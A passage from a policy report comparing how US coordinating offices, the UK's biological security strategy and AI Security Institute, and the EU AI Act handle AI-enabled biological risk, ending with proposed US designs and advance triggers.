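But a merger does not remove the need to coordinate with organizations that stay outside it. The FBI, the CIA and HHS's main health agencies stayed outside, so the White House still needed a homeland security adviser. Congress also kept most of its old committees. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that at least 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over the new department.

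The merger also weakened the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which lost its independence and some of its responsibilities when it became part of the department. After the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored much of what the agency had lost. An independent agency might have failed too, because the storm was exceptionally destructive and state and local officials made serious mistakes.

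### Comparing the four offices

| Office | Strongest relevant power on paper | Recorded use | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Drug Control Policy | Certification and control over some spending | Changed at least two departments' requests for fiscal year 1999 | Unknown. Deaths rose sharply and then fell, for many reasons |
| Director of National Intelligence | Writing the national intelligence budget and directing collection | Budget use mostly secret. The White House overruled an important order in 2009 | Unknown. Successes are often secret |
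| National Cyber Director | Advice on budgets | Joint priorities with OMB from 2022 to 2024 | Unknown. The strategy lacked measures of results |
| Homeland Security, 2001–2002 | Certification of funding needs to OMB | Contributed to a large budget that most officials already wanted | Too brief to judge |

The Pentagon refused to follow ONDCP's recommendation, which shows that the words "shall comply" in a statute do not guarantee compliance. Blair's dispute with the CIA shows that an order from a superior official does not guarantee it either. But certification can influence a department, since HHS changed its request after ONDCP threatened not to certify it.

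The cases cannot show how often certification works, or whether a coordinator with stronger powers achieves better results. Presidents and Congress tend to create strong coordinators for problems that departments are already failing to solve. High overdose deaths, for example, might be the reason a drug czar exists rather than a sign that the post failed. The four offices also differed in secrecy, funding, staff and access to the President, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single power.

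A fairer test would compare similar programs in the same year, some subject to certification and others not, and follow their budgets through OMB and Congress. The four agencies GAO examined come closest, but all four were subject to ONDCP's review. Even a good comparison of budgets would not show whether the extra money reduced drug use.

### The case against strong coordinators

A small coordinating office can create a lot of work for other agencies. In 1997, the Customs Service spent two to three weeks extracting drug items from its budget for ONDCP, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had to submit the same information twice in different formats. ONDCP still asks for detailed proof of compliance. It expects the Department of Education's inspector general to certify that the department's summer budget submission was on time and unaltered (Department of Education Office of Inspector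 General, 2025).

The coordinator's own office can also grow, and a large central staff is easy to criticize as duplication. Cuts to the duplicated work can eliminate a specialist unit too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, called her office bloated and announced she would cut it by more than 40 percent. The same reorganization ended the separate center for biosecurity intelligence.

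Strong coordinators can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose a coordinator makes an agency spend $10 million on testing AI models, and the agency pays for it by closing a program that monitors livestock disease. If an outbreak then goes unnoticed, the agency can blame the coordinator, who can reply that the agency chose what to close. ONDCP's law partly solves this by requiring agencies to report how a change would affect their other work. In cybersecurity, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy has called for a clearer division of policy responsibility between the cyber director and other senior officials.

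Every extra approval takes time. The Pentagon usually finished its budget in late December, so ONDCP had to judge a draft in the autumn or wait until it was too late to change anything. A coordinator's approval can also delay an agency that wants to move money quickly, but the 30-day limit in ONDCP's law reduces this risk by letting the agency proceed to Congress if the director does not reply. A similar limit would suit AI testing, because important models can come out only a few months apart.

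A coordinator may also favor one goal at the expense of others. In its certification, ONDCP judges whether an agency is spending enough on drug control, not whether it is spending too much or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. GAO describes the judgement as subjective, with ONDCP's analysts deciding whether a budget request fits the strategy, covers its priorities and looks large enough.

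The goal itself can also be too narrow. About 67 percent of the drug budget for fiscal year 1999 went to reducing the supply of drugs, such as by intercepting shipments, and 33 percent to reducing demand, such as through treatment. Researchers at a 2008 congressional hearing criticized the continuing emphasis on supply and law enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War on Drugs* (2009). A strong coordinator can help correct such an imbalance, as McCaffrey tried to do with treatment, but can also impose too narrow a goal on every agency.

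Congress can make this worse by deciding in advance what the coordinator should conclude. For example, it forbids ONDCP to spend its money on studies or contracts about legalizing the most strictly controlled drugs. A coordinator for AI-enabled biological misuse would need to be free to report whatever it finds, including that a danger is smaller than feared and that an agency could safely spend less on it.

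## How the United Kingdom and the European Union divide the work

Britain has a single published plan for biological security and a better-funded AI testing institute than the United States. However, British law does not require developers to hand over models for testing. The European Union can fine a developer for withholding information, but its 27 member states control the intelligence services that might know who wants to misuse a model.

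### The British strategy

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, set the goal of making the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. In it, ministers promised a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament. According to HSToday's *UK to Launch Biothreats Radar*, a senior official under that minister oversees the strategy until 2030, with support from a Biological Security Coordination Unit in the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the others.

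Critics of Britain's COVID-19 response had complained that nobody knew who was responsible for what. The Center for Global Development found that the 2023 strategy set out each department's tasks in some detail. It also noted that the previous strategy, from 2018, had not mentioned AI.

The strategy has 15 intended outcomes, and each has at least one lead body. These are the ones that matter most for AI-enabled biological misuse:

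| Outcome | Lead |
|---|---|
| Biothreats Radar, data sharing, exercises and response plans | Cabinet Office |
| Responsible innovation, including AI and DNA screening | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| Keeping biological weapons from states and groups | Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint government unit |
| National disease surveillance | UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) |
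| Microbial forensics, which traces where a pathogen came from | Ministry of Defence |
| Vaccines and treatments within 100 days | Health department and UKHSA |

In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni argues that the British plan takes a distinct approach to each biological risk, while American strategies are usually less specific, which makes them harder for agencies to carry out. Naming a lead department makes it less likely that nobody is responsible for a task. But the lead may still need another department's money or data, and three departments share the lead on infectious disease.

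The Cabinet Office handles such problems mostly through meetings. According to the UK Government's second implementation report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a director general, one of the most senior ranks in the civil service, chairs a quarterly meeting where departments discuss how to reduce risks that several of them share. Departments also report their progress to a central database twice a year. Of the powers that American coordinators hold, this arrangement includes convening, access to data and some review of plans. The government does not describe any power for the chair to overrule a department or move its money.

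A British coordinator may need such powers less. The Prime Minister can settle disputes between ministers in Cabinet, and the Treasury negotiates every department's budget. The government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so departments normally receive the money the Treasury has agreed to provide. In the United States, Congress can still refuse funding that the White House budget office supports.

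The British arrangement has also lasted longer than most American ones. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government wrote the strategy, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* acknowledges that Labour also stepped up its delivery. Starmer's government ended in 2026, but the next government presented its new AI biosecurity program as an addition to the same strategy.

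### The Biothreats Radar

The Biothreats Radar is an online display of outbreaks and other biological threats to people, animals and plants. A team in the Cabinet Office's National Situation Centre built the prototype and gave it to officials in May 2025. The radar combines open sources with official assessments and shows how much capacity the health system has left, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025).

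By July 2026, 14 departments and agencies were using the Radar. Officials tested it in Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal, and relied on it during a real hantavirus outbreak linked to a cruise ship.

The Radar has much the same purpose as the National Biosurveillance Integration Center in the United States, which struggled for years to get data from other agencies. To make sharing easier, British officials set up a brokerage service that handles data requests and a searchable catalogue where government analysts can see which datasets exist. The catalogue listed 49 important pathogen datasets in July 2026, and the government plans to add more than 70. It has also said departments should share data by default and refuse only for a good reason, such as a duty under privacy law.

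The number of users shows that departments find the Radar worth opening. GAO could not say the same of the American center's daily call in 2015. User numbers are not evidence, though, that anyone has spotted an outbreak sooner because of the Radar. The Cabinet Office was also still planning to develop a way to share classified data through it.

The Radar would be of limited use for detecting a change in AI because it tracks pathogens and outbreaks. It could show the consequences of an attack, but probably not that a new chatbot had become much better at virology. The government does not list AI test results among the Radar's inputs, so those results have to reach officials some other way.

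### How a test result could lead to spending

The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests AI models for the British government. It has a permanent team that evaluates how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and it has helped companies develop their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Like CAISI, it depends on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily.

The institute was nonetheless the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A biological finding could take much longer, since a laboratory trial alone can last for months.

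News Times puts the government's backing for the institute at £360 million, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The first figure seems to be a total and the second covers one year, so the gap in annual spending is smaller than it looks, though probably still large.

By June 2025, the British government had also created a joint "all source" assessment of who might carry out chemical, biological and radiological attacks and how, to guide policy across departments. It has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the institute's results or how it records disagreement.

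The UK used this system publicly when officials found bird flu in a sheep in England. The animal health agency, the environment department and UKHSA quickly shared their data, and a standing group of experts produced a joint risk assessment. The experts had samples from the animal, whereas a group assessing AI would have to judge attacks that nobody has attempted, using test results, some of which belong to companies.

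Suppose the AI Security Institute finds that a chatbot can help novices complete a difficult laboratory step. DSIT could itself respond to part of the problem, because it leads on the government's DNA screening guidance. If the finding meant Britain needed more of a particular drug, the health department or UKHSA would have to act. DSIT could raise the matter at the quarterly meeting. In July 2026 the government said it would use these meetings to make sure departments' priorities covered the risks of rapid technological change. The health department would then have to find the money in its own budget, ask the Treasury for more or apply to a shared fund.

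Britain's shared fund, the Integrated Security Fund, pays for projects against the most serious threats to national security, whichever department runs them. It resembles the shared budget line that American coordinators have usually lacked.

In the year to July 2026, the government allocated £15 million from the fund to gaps in biological security. The fund's projects include:

- automated detection tools for the Radar
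- data-sharing agreements with private veterinary laboratories
- tests of imported meat for pet food
- an exercise in which testers look for weaknesses in how laboratories secure pathogens and toxins

None of the projects the government names would test an AI model, although the government says it keeps some of its work secret.

The £15 million is less than 1 percent of the £1.83 billion the government has announced for a network of national biosecurity centers. The UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* explains that the network will formalize cooperation between UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the military's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. These laboratories could help assess AI risks, but more than half of the £1.83 billion is for the animal and plant health site at Weybridge. The published record contains no example of a British AI test that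 led to a particular purchase or a binding rule.

### What Britain delivered by July 2026

In July 2026, the government reported progress on all 15 outcomes and said it was on track to meet its medium-term commitments by 2028, but its more detailed account is more mixed.

| Commitment for the previous year | What the government reported in July 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Put the Biothreats Radar into full operation | 14 departments and agencies use it | Mostly met |
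| Set up a service to broker data between departments | The service exists | Met |
| Hold a national pandemic exercise | It held Exercise Pegasus, with findings to follow in winter | Met |
| Develop policy on the misuse of sensitive biological data | It published guidance for major holders of genomic data | Partly met |
| Implement guidance on DNA synthesis screening | It surveyed how widely people use the guidance | Unclear |
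| Write a standard procedure for microbial forensics | It produced a draft | Unfinished |
| Expand rapid genetic testing for infections from 10 to "up to 30" hospital groups | 18 sites were taking part | Short of the maximum |

The target in the last row was worded as "up to" 30, so the government could say it had kept its promise with 18, although it had added only 8 of a possible 20. The project itself seems useful because it identifies a severe respiratory infection in about seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. It also analyses all the genetic material in a sample, so it might detect an engineered pathogen that nobody had thought to test for.

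Progress has been slowest on legal duties. In 2025, the UK government said it could turn its voluntary DNA screening guidance into law if necessary. A year later, it had not decided whether to do so and gave itself another 12 months. It also promised to "scope options to legislate" against the risks of AI-enabled biological capabilities as soon as parliamentary time allows. A department could keep that promise by listing options, even if Parliament never passed a law.

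The government made two other promises about AI and biology for the year to July 2027. The AI Security Institute would publish a second report on trends in frontier AI, including its biological capabilities, and DSIT would review whether the guidance on genomic data should become law. It is too early to judge either promise.

In the meantime, Britain has a weaker version of the American approach, which works through research funding. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has updated its expectations for work that people could misuse. It could in principle require grant holders to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, as the White House now does. Like the American requirement, this would not cover private customers.

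Outside reviewers have mostly approved of the plan but worried about its delivery. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* says the real test was always whether the government would match its ambitions with money and a coherent way of operating. The Tony Blair Institute wants ministers to deliver the plan faster and introduce strong safeguards for DNA synthesis. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the planned exercises but said they are useful only if someone is responsible for fixing the weaknesses they reveal. Once the government publishes the findings of Exercise Pegasus, it will be possible to check whether anyone has been given that responsibility.

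The Council on Strategic Risks took a similar view in 2023, calling the strategy an important step that needed "sustained attention on implementation". Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* quotes this assessment from the council's later review by Christopher East. East describes the strategy as a form of deterrence by denial, which means discouraging attacks by making them less likely to succeed.

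The government's own reports cannot show whether that deterrence works. They mostly count things the government has done, such as publishing guidance or opening a laboratory. A better measure for DNA screening would be the share of realistic but harmless test orders that British suppliers catch.

### The National AI Biosecurity Initiative

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, made up of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. The AI Security Institute will receive a further £120 million.

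Press reports of £165 million and £100 million match the Treasury's figures. The £300 million in Paul's *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* combines £100 million of public money with up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gives the amounts in euros, but the dollar conversion shows they should be pounds.

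The Treasury did not say over how many years it would spend the £165 million. It is also unclear how much of the money is new. In July, the government had already announced £115 million for defenses against AI threats, partly to improve biological security, and the two sums may overlap.

The companies are mostly providing credits, which let the lab use their AI models for free. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's description of the lab, gives the details. OpenAI will provide £100 million in credits and computing power, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, as well as technical support. Both will give the lab special access to their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models of biology, will collaborate on research and offer some of their tools.

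Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount in cash, because it cannot use them to pay a virologist or buy a freezer, and it may not need £200 million worth of AI. Credits may also cost the companies less than their stated value. If a company spends 40 pence (an invented figure) to provide a service it sells for £1, then £100 million in credits costs it £40 million, or less if the lab doesn't use them all.

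The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will partner with UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and work with the medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed medicines. A scientific committee with members from universities, industry and charities will advise it. The announcement named no director, site or opening date, and the government has yet to explain how it will choose the committee.

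Reid sees the lab as part of a wider British strategy to create new institutions outside existing departments. Such a body can hire scientists quickly and pay them more than the civil service would. But the announcement gives the lab no power over its partner agencies. If the lab designs a promising vaccine, it will still depend on the health department to buy it.

#### Whether company support creates a conflict of interest

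OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the models that could help an attacker, and they would benefit if the public saw AI mainly as a defense against biological threats. They will also be major supporters of a public-interest body working on those threats. Lab staff who depend on the companies' credits might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed OpenAI or Anthropic.

The conflict is less serious at the lab than it would be at the AI Security Institute, because the lab's main job is not to judge whether a company's model is safe. The institute does that, and its new £120 million is public money. The lab also needs the best AI models available, and it would be odd for the government to refuse them when they are offered for free.

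The risk is greater in the lab's choice of tools and in its advice. Once its scientists have built their software around one company's model, switching to a competitor takes time and money, so the government could end up paying full price when the credits run out. The lab may also advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, a market in which its sponsors have an interest.

Close ties between the companies and the government make the issue more sensitive. Reid quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford of Anthropic, who previously advised the Prime Minister on AI. This connection gives the government a good reason to publish the agreements with the companies, although it does not show that anyone acted improperly.

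The announcement contains no rules on conflicts of interest. The government could require the lab to publish how many credits it uses and what it receives in return, and forbid the companies from withdrawing credits because of an unwelcome finding. It could also exclude people with a financial interest in the companies from the scientific committee's discussions of which models to use. These rules would be easiest to agree on before the lab starts to rely on the credits.

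### What the European Union can demand

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives the European Commission legal powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind the leading chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission exercises most of these powers through its AI Office.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can add or remove models. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

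The AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

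These powers apply to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. An American developer can decline to work with CAISI or the AI Security Institute, but to avoid the AI Act it would have to keep its model out of the EU market.

#### Biological risk in the code of practice

The AI Act does not specify in detail how to test a model for biological misuse. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that providers can follow to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still obey the law and show in another way that it does.

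Under the code, every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks for its most powerful models. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The provider must consider whether its model would make it much easier for someone to develop, obtain or use such a weapon, or would make an attack much more harmful.

The provider then works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its own thresholds and explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model. Companies therefore still choose their own thresholds, as they do in the United States, but a European official can ask for the evidence behind them and challenge the answer. The official could also ask why a company had changed a threshold.

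#### Specialized biological models

Most biological design tools probably fall outside these rules, because they are not general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, even if they meet these criteria.

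Training ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ calculations, ten times the guidelines' threshold for general-purpose models. ESM3 would probably still not count as a general-purpose model, because it generates proteins. Even if it did, its training used only a tenth of the computing power at which the law presumes systemic risk.

The AI Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, which would cover many academic tools. There are sensible reasons for these limits. The EU wanted to regulate models that could affect many parts of society at once, and rules designed for the largest companies could overwhelm a university laboratory. But a model's size is a poor guide to its biological danger. A small model trained on the right viral data could be more useful to a skilled attacker than a large general-purpose model.

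The rules may still apply when a chatbot operates a design tool for its user. The chatbot's provider has to consider how people could combine its model with other tools, so it might have to test whether the combination helps a novice. Nobody would have to run the same test for a skilled scientist who used the design tool directly.

#### Intelligence and purchases

The AI Office can find out what a model does, but it has no intelligence officers. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and let them withhold information if sharing it would harm their essential security interests. The EU's own small intelligence center relies mainly on what national services choose to send.

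| Step | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The AI Security Institute, with the developer's consent | Providers must test the most powerful general models, and the AI Office can evaluate them |
| Judging who might attack | National intelligence, combined in an "all source" assessment | 27 sets of national services, which share what they choose |
| Buying countermeasures | The health department and UKHSA | Mostly member states, with some joint purchases and EU stockpiles |
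| Screening DNA orders | Voluntary guidance | No EU-wide duty, but the Commission has proposed one |

If the AI Office learned that a model gave dangerous advice about a particular virus, it could order the provider to fix the problem without knowing whether any group was interested in the virus. That is an advantage over a system that needs a joint assessment before anyone can act. But deciding whether to buy more vaccine would require intelligence about such groups, as well as help from the Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, and from national governments. The AI Office must also protect companies' trade secrets, which limits what it can pass on.

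The EU's Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) already treats biological attacks as a priority. In 2022 it listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one of the three most serious types of health threat facing the EU. HERA can help governments buy vaccines and drugs together, but each government decides whether to join. Some may hold back, hoping their neighbors will buy enough for everyone.

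Britain and the EU have begun to compare their approaches, and the UK Government reports a technical exchange on engineering biology that included DNA screening. Sharing screening methods would be fairly easy because much of the work does not involve secrets. Agreeing to share model test results would be harder, because developers gave the British institute access for its own testing and may object if the results reach a body that can fine them.

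The EU's legal powers are too new for anyone to judge their effect on biological risk. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the AI Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until August 2026. Even a long record of compliance would show mainly that companies had tested their models and filed reports, and they might have done much of that anyway.

The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers, whether or not the research has public funding. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to it. If they do, inspectors could get clearer evidence of whether the law works by sending harmless test orders to suppliers before and after it takes effect and counting how many get through.

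## Designs proposed for the United States

The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a biological risk, but no US agency has a comparable power. American commissions, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed several ways to act on a finding, from a new White House office to mandatory testing. Applying each proposal to the same problem makes them easier to compare.

### A finding with a 60-day deadline

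Suppose that on 1 March a joint assessment finds that a new chatbot crosses an agreed threshold for biological risk. Users can bypass its filter and get reliable help with a laboratory step where novices usually fail. The assessors conclude that the developer must strengthen the filter by 30 April, 60 days later. The developer objects that a stricter filter would also block vaccine researchers. Testing the new filter will cost the government $3 million that nobody has budgeted.

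A good design would specify who can obtain the model, who must respond to the finding in writing, who resolves disputes, who pays for the test and who checks the new filter. CAISI can ask for the model, but the developer can refuse. No federal law clearly requires the developer or any department to respond to the finding. The White House could pressure both, but a developer that refused to change its filter would probably not be breaking any federal rule.

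### New leadership at the White House

Friedrichs (2026), the first director of the White House pandemic office, proposes a White House Office of Biopreparedness in *American Biodefense*, a report from a bipartisan CSIS working group. The new office would be a senior directorate of the NSC. It would update the national biodefense strategy, write a single investment plan for Congress, review the country's vaccines and drugs every year, and coordinate the response to an outbreak.

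The office would have "budget integration authority" over eight departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the intelligence agencies. Friedrichs compares this to the authority of ODNI, whose director writes the national intelligence budget under a detailed statute. A president could set up an NSC directorate without Congress, but lasting control over departments' budgets would need an act of Congress.

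The CSIS plan would improve the assessment. Friedrichs wants ODNI to restore its biological threat unit and report each year on risks from AI and biotechnology. The plan would do less about AI developers. The White House science office would have to work with leading AI companies on safety practices, but it could not make a company hand over a model. Friedrichs also wants a biosafety body in the Commerce Department with enforcement powers, but he describes those powers as covering laboratories that handle potential pandemic pathogens.

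The $3 million would also be a problem, because the list of departments whose budgets the office would integrate includes neither Commerce, which runs CAISI, nor Homeland Security. Congress could solve this by adding them. The office would be in a much stronger position if the finding called for more of a drug instead of a better filter, because HHS, which buys the drugs, is on the list.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body of legislators and outside experts, recommends a White House office with a broader purpose, the National Biotechnology Coordination Office, in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). A director appointed by the President would coordinate agencies' work on biotechnology competition and regulation, according to The National Law Review. NSCEB's *Elevate Biotechnology Across the Executive Branch* states that the agencies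 would still run their own programs.

Members of Congress then introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act in both chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The House bill would authorize $22 million for fiscal year 2026, $35 million for 2027 and $25 million for each of the next three years, PolicyRisk reports. In most years, that is slightly more than the drug policy office requested for its 72 staff. A Senate committee held a hearing in March 2026, according to BillTrack50. In June, Representative Stephanie Bice, a Republican who sits on the commission, submitted a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The commission's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists it as number 466, though submitted amendments are not guaranteed a vote.

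*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bice, 2026) would let the director call meetings, advise OMB on "tracking and adjusting agency spending", and use other agencies' staff with their consent. The National Science Foundation would hire and pay the office's employees, but the amendment authorizes no money for this. Eight agencies would each send an official of assistant-secretary rank to an interagency committee, where the director would be only one of three co-chairs.

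This office could not obtain the chatbot either. Its committee would include Commerce and HHS but not Homeland Security or ODNI, so the people who know most about possible attackers would be missing. OMB would step in if the agencies could not agree on how to regulate a biotechnology product, but a chatbot is probably not one. GAO would have up to three years to begin reviewing how well the agencies worked together. The office would be more useful in, say, a dispute over which agency should approve an engineered plant, since that is closer to what NSCEB designed it for.

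The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) calls for a single biodefense budget, based on the national strategy, with the Vice President in the lead. The commission expects this budget to show where agencies should fund work jointly and to include measures of what works. In the 60-day case, the Vice President could phone the Commerce Secretary and get a test started the same day, but the joint budget could pay for it only if someone had set money aside at least a year earlier. Vice presidents have little legal power of their own over departments, so officials would comply because they expected the President to agree. The developer would face political pressure but no new legal duty.

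### Power over the developer

The Belfer Center proposes that Congress regulate AI companies directly. Developers of high-risk AI would have to test it for biological dangers before release, monitor it for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body, perhaps CAISI, would set the testing standards. To ease the burden, the government could offer companies that accept independent audits and thorough adversarial testing tax credits, preference in government purchasing or some protection from lawsuits.

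Under such a law, the developer in the example would already have tested its chatbot, and its monitoring might show how users were getting past the filter. But a body that sets testing standards does not automatically have the power to order a new filter by 30 April. Congress would have to add that power, create a way to appeal such orders, and decide which models the law covers. The Belfer Center proposes thresholds for computing power and biological capability. If a model had to exceed both, the law could exclude a small biological design tool that takes little computing power to train.

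The Belfer Center's plan includes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would release emergency money automatically under conditions set in advance. The fund would pay for disease monitoring, not model tests, but Congress could create a small fund of the same kind for tests. A confirmed finding would then release the $3 million without a new appropriation. The center also proposes a dedicated biosecurity team at HHS to coordinate across the government. This team could warn the people who monitor outbreaks, but it would have trouble giving instructions to the Commerce Department.

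The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce safeguards. Officials would define the safety outcomes they want, and the auditors would check whether each developer had achieved them, using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. An auditor who already knew a model could probably check a new filter faster than a government team unfamiliar with the model. However, if developers choose and pay their auditors, the most lenient auditor may get the most business. The government could instead assign the auditors itself and retest some of the models they approve.

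Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in a testing program run by the Energy Department. The department could demand the model's code and its weights, the numbers the model learns during training. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is only 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a day, so the ban on releasing the model would probably matter more.

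The Energy Department could start testing the chatbot quickly at its national laboratories. But the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require the developer only to take part in testing before release, not to pass. If the chatbot did badly, the department could recommend new rules to Congress but would lack clear authority to order a new filter. A bill from December 2024 would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release, but it expired with that Congress a few weeks later. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill will expire in January 2027 unless it passes first.

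### Strengthening the agencies that already exist

Congress could give CAISI the legal power to demand models without creating a new office. HHS would keep its pathogen specialists, ODNI would keep its intelligence analysts, and each agency would get more money or authority where it falls short.

Besides a new office, NSCEB recommended that every relevant agency name a senior official for biotechnology. NSCEB's *Additional Considerations* (2025) illustrates the need with the Agriculture Department, which had one person to coordinate biotechnology across the whole department. The Energy Department's nuclear security laboratories already assess biological risks, but NSCEB describes those programs as "incidental and inadequately empowered" and wants Congress to strengthen them. NSCEB also proposes that the Defense Department build a system to detect unfamiliar pathogens, beginning at selected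 bases overseas.

In September 2026, the Republican chairs of the House science committee and its oversight panel wrote to the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation to ask what further powers or resources they need, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). They did not write to the Commerce Department, whose testers cannot make a company cooperate.

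Legislators face a similar choice over protecting biotechnology companies and data from attack. The Belfer Center wants the government to make biotechnology a new critical infrastructure sector, with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and HHS jointly responsible for it. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes a September 2026 bill that would instead give Homeland Security 45 days to plan how to protect biotechnology within the existing sectors. The bill's approach would be quicker to set up, but a company might still have to deal with officials from several sectors.

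Existing agencies also have a head start in the 60-day case, because Bice's amendment would give the President 180 days just to open the biotechnology office, three times as long as the developer has to fix its filter. That delay would happen only once, but existing agencies would permanently lack anyone to settle disputes between them. If HHS agreed with the developer that the new filter would block too much vaccine research and Commerce disagreed, the White House would still have to decide.

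### How each design would handle the 60 days

The table gives the likeliest answers. Several depend on details that Congress or the White House would have to fill in.

| Design | Who obtains the model | Who answers in writing | Who settles a dispute | Who pays for the test | Who checks the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangements | CAISI, with consent | Anyone who chooses to | White House, between agencies | CAISI | CAISI, with consent |
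| CSIS office | CAISI, with consent | Agencies, if the NSC insists | NSC, between agencies | CAISI, outside the joint budget | CAISI, with consent |
| Biotechnology office | CAISI, with consent | Agencies that agree to | OMB, on product rules only | An agency that agrees to | CAISI, with consent |
| Vice President with a joint budget | CAISI, with consent | Agencies, if the Vice President insists | Vice President, between agencies | Joint budget, if planned ahead | CAISI, with consent |
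| Belfer Center's mandatory testing | Testers, by law | Developer, on incidents | A regulator, if Congress allows | Developer or regulator | Testers, under federal standards |
| Licensed auditors | Auditor | Developer, to the auditor | Government, through licensing | Probably the developer | Auditor |
| Energy Department bill | Energy Department, by law | Developer, on request | Nobody clearly | Energy Department | Energy Department |
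| Stronger existing agencies | CAISI, if Congress gives it the power | Each agency's named official | White House, between agencies | CAISI | CAISI |

The White House designs would help departments resolve disputes with each other, but developers could still refuse to cooperate. Mandatory testing would give the government more control over developers but do less to resolve these disputes. Congress could combine the two approaches by giving one agency the legal power to test models and order changes, and assigning one White House official to resolve the departments' disputes.

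Deadlines would still matter. For example, the developer and each department named in the finding might have 15 days to accept it or explain their objections in writing. The White House official would then have 10 days to decide, leaving the developer 35 days to build the filter and have it tested.

Control over departments' budgets matters less here than in many other cases, because the developer would pay to change its own filter. If the assessors had instead found that the country needed a new vaccine, legal power over the developer would do little good, and the joint budget that CSIS and the Bipartisan Commission want would be much more useful.

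### Triggers agreed in advance

Even with those deadlines, the argument over the finding could take 25 of the 60 days. Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, wants officials to settle such arguments before there is a finding.

He describes a night in 2023 when the Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus had begun spreading between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. His team had already agreed to alert the President if there was sustained spread between people. They and health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years, found no unexpected rise, and did not alert the President.

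This is one case, described by the official who made the decision, and the alarm was false. It does not show how well the trigger would have worked in a real pandemic, when waiting for evidence of sustained spread could dangerously delay the response. But Panjabi's team did start investigating at the first report, and only the expensive response had to wait for the trigger.

For AI, he proposes three triggers.

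| What would set it off | What Panjabi pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
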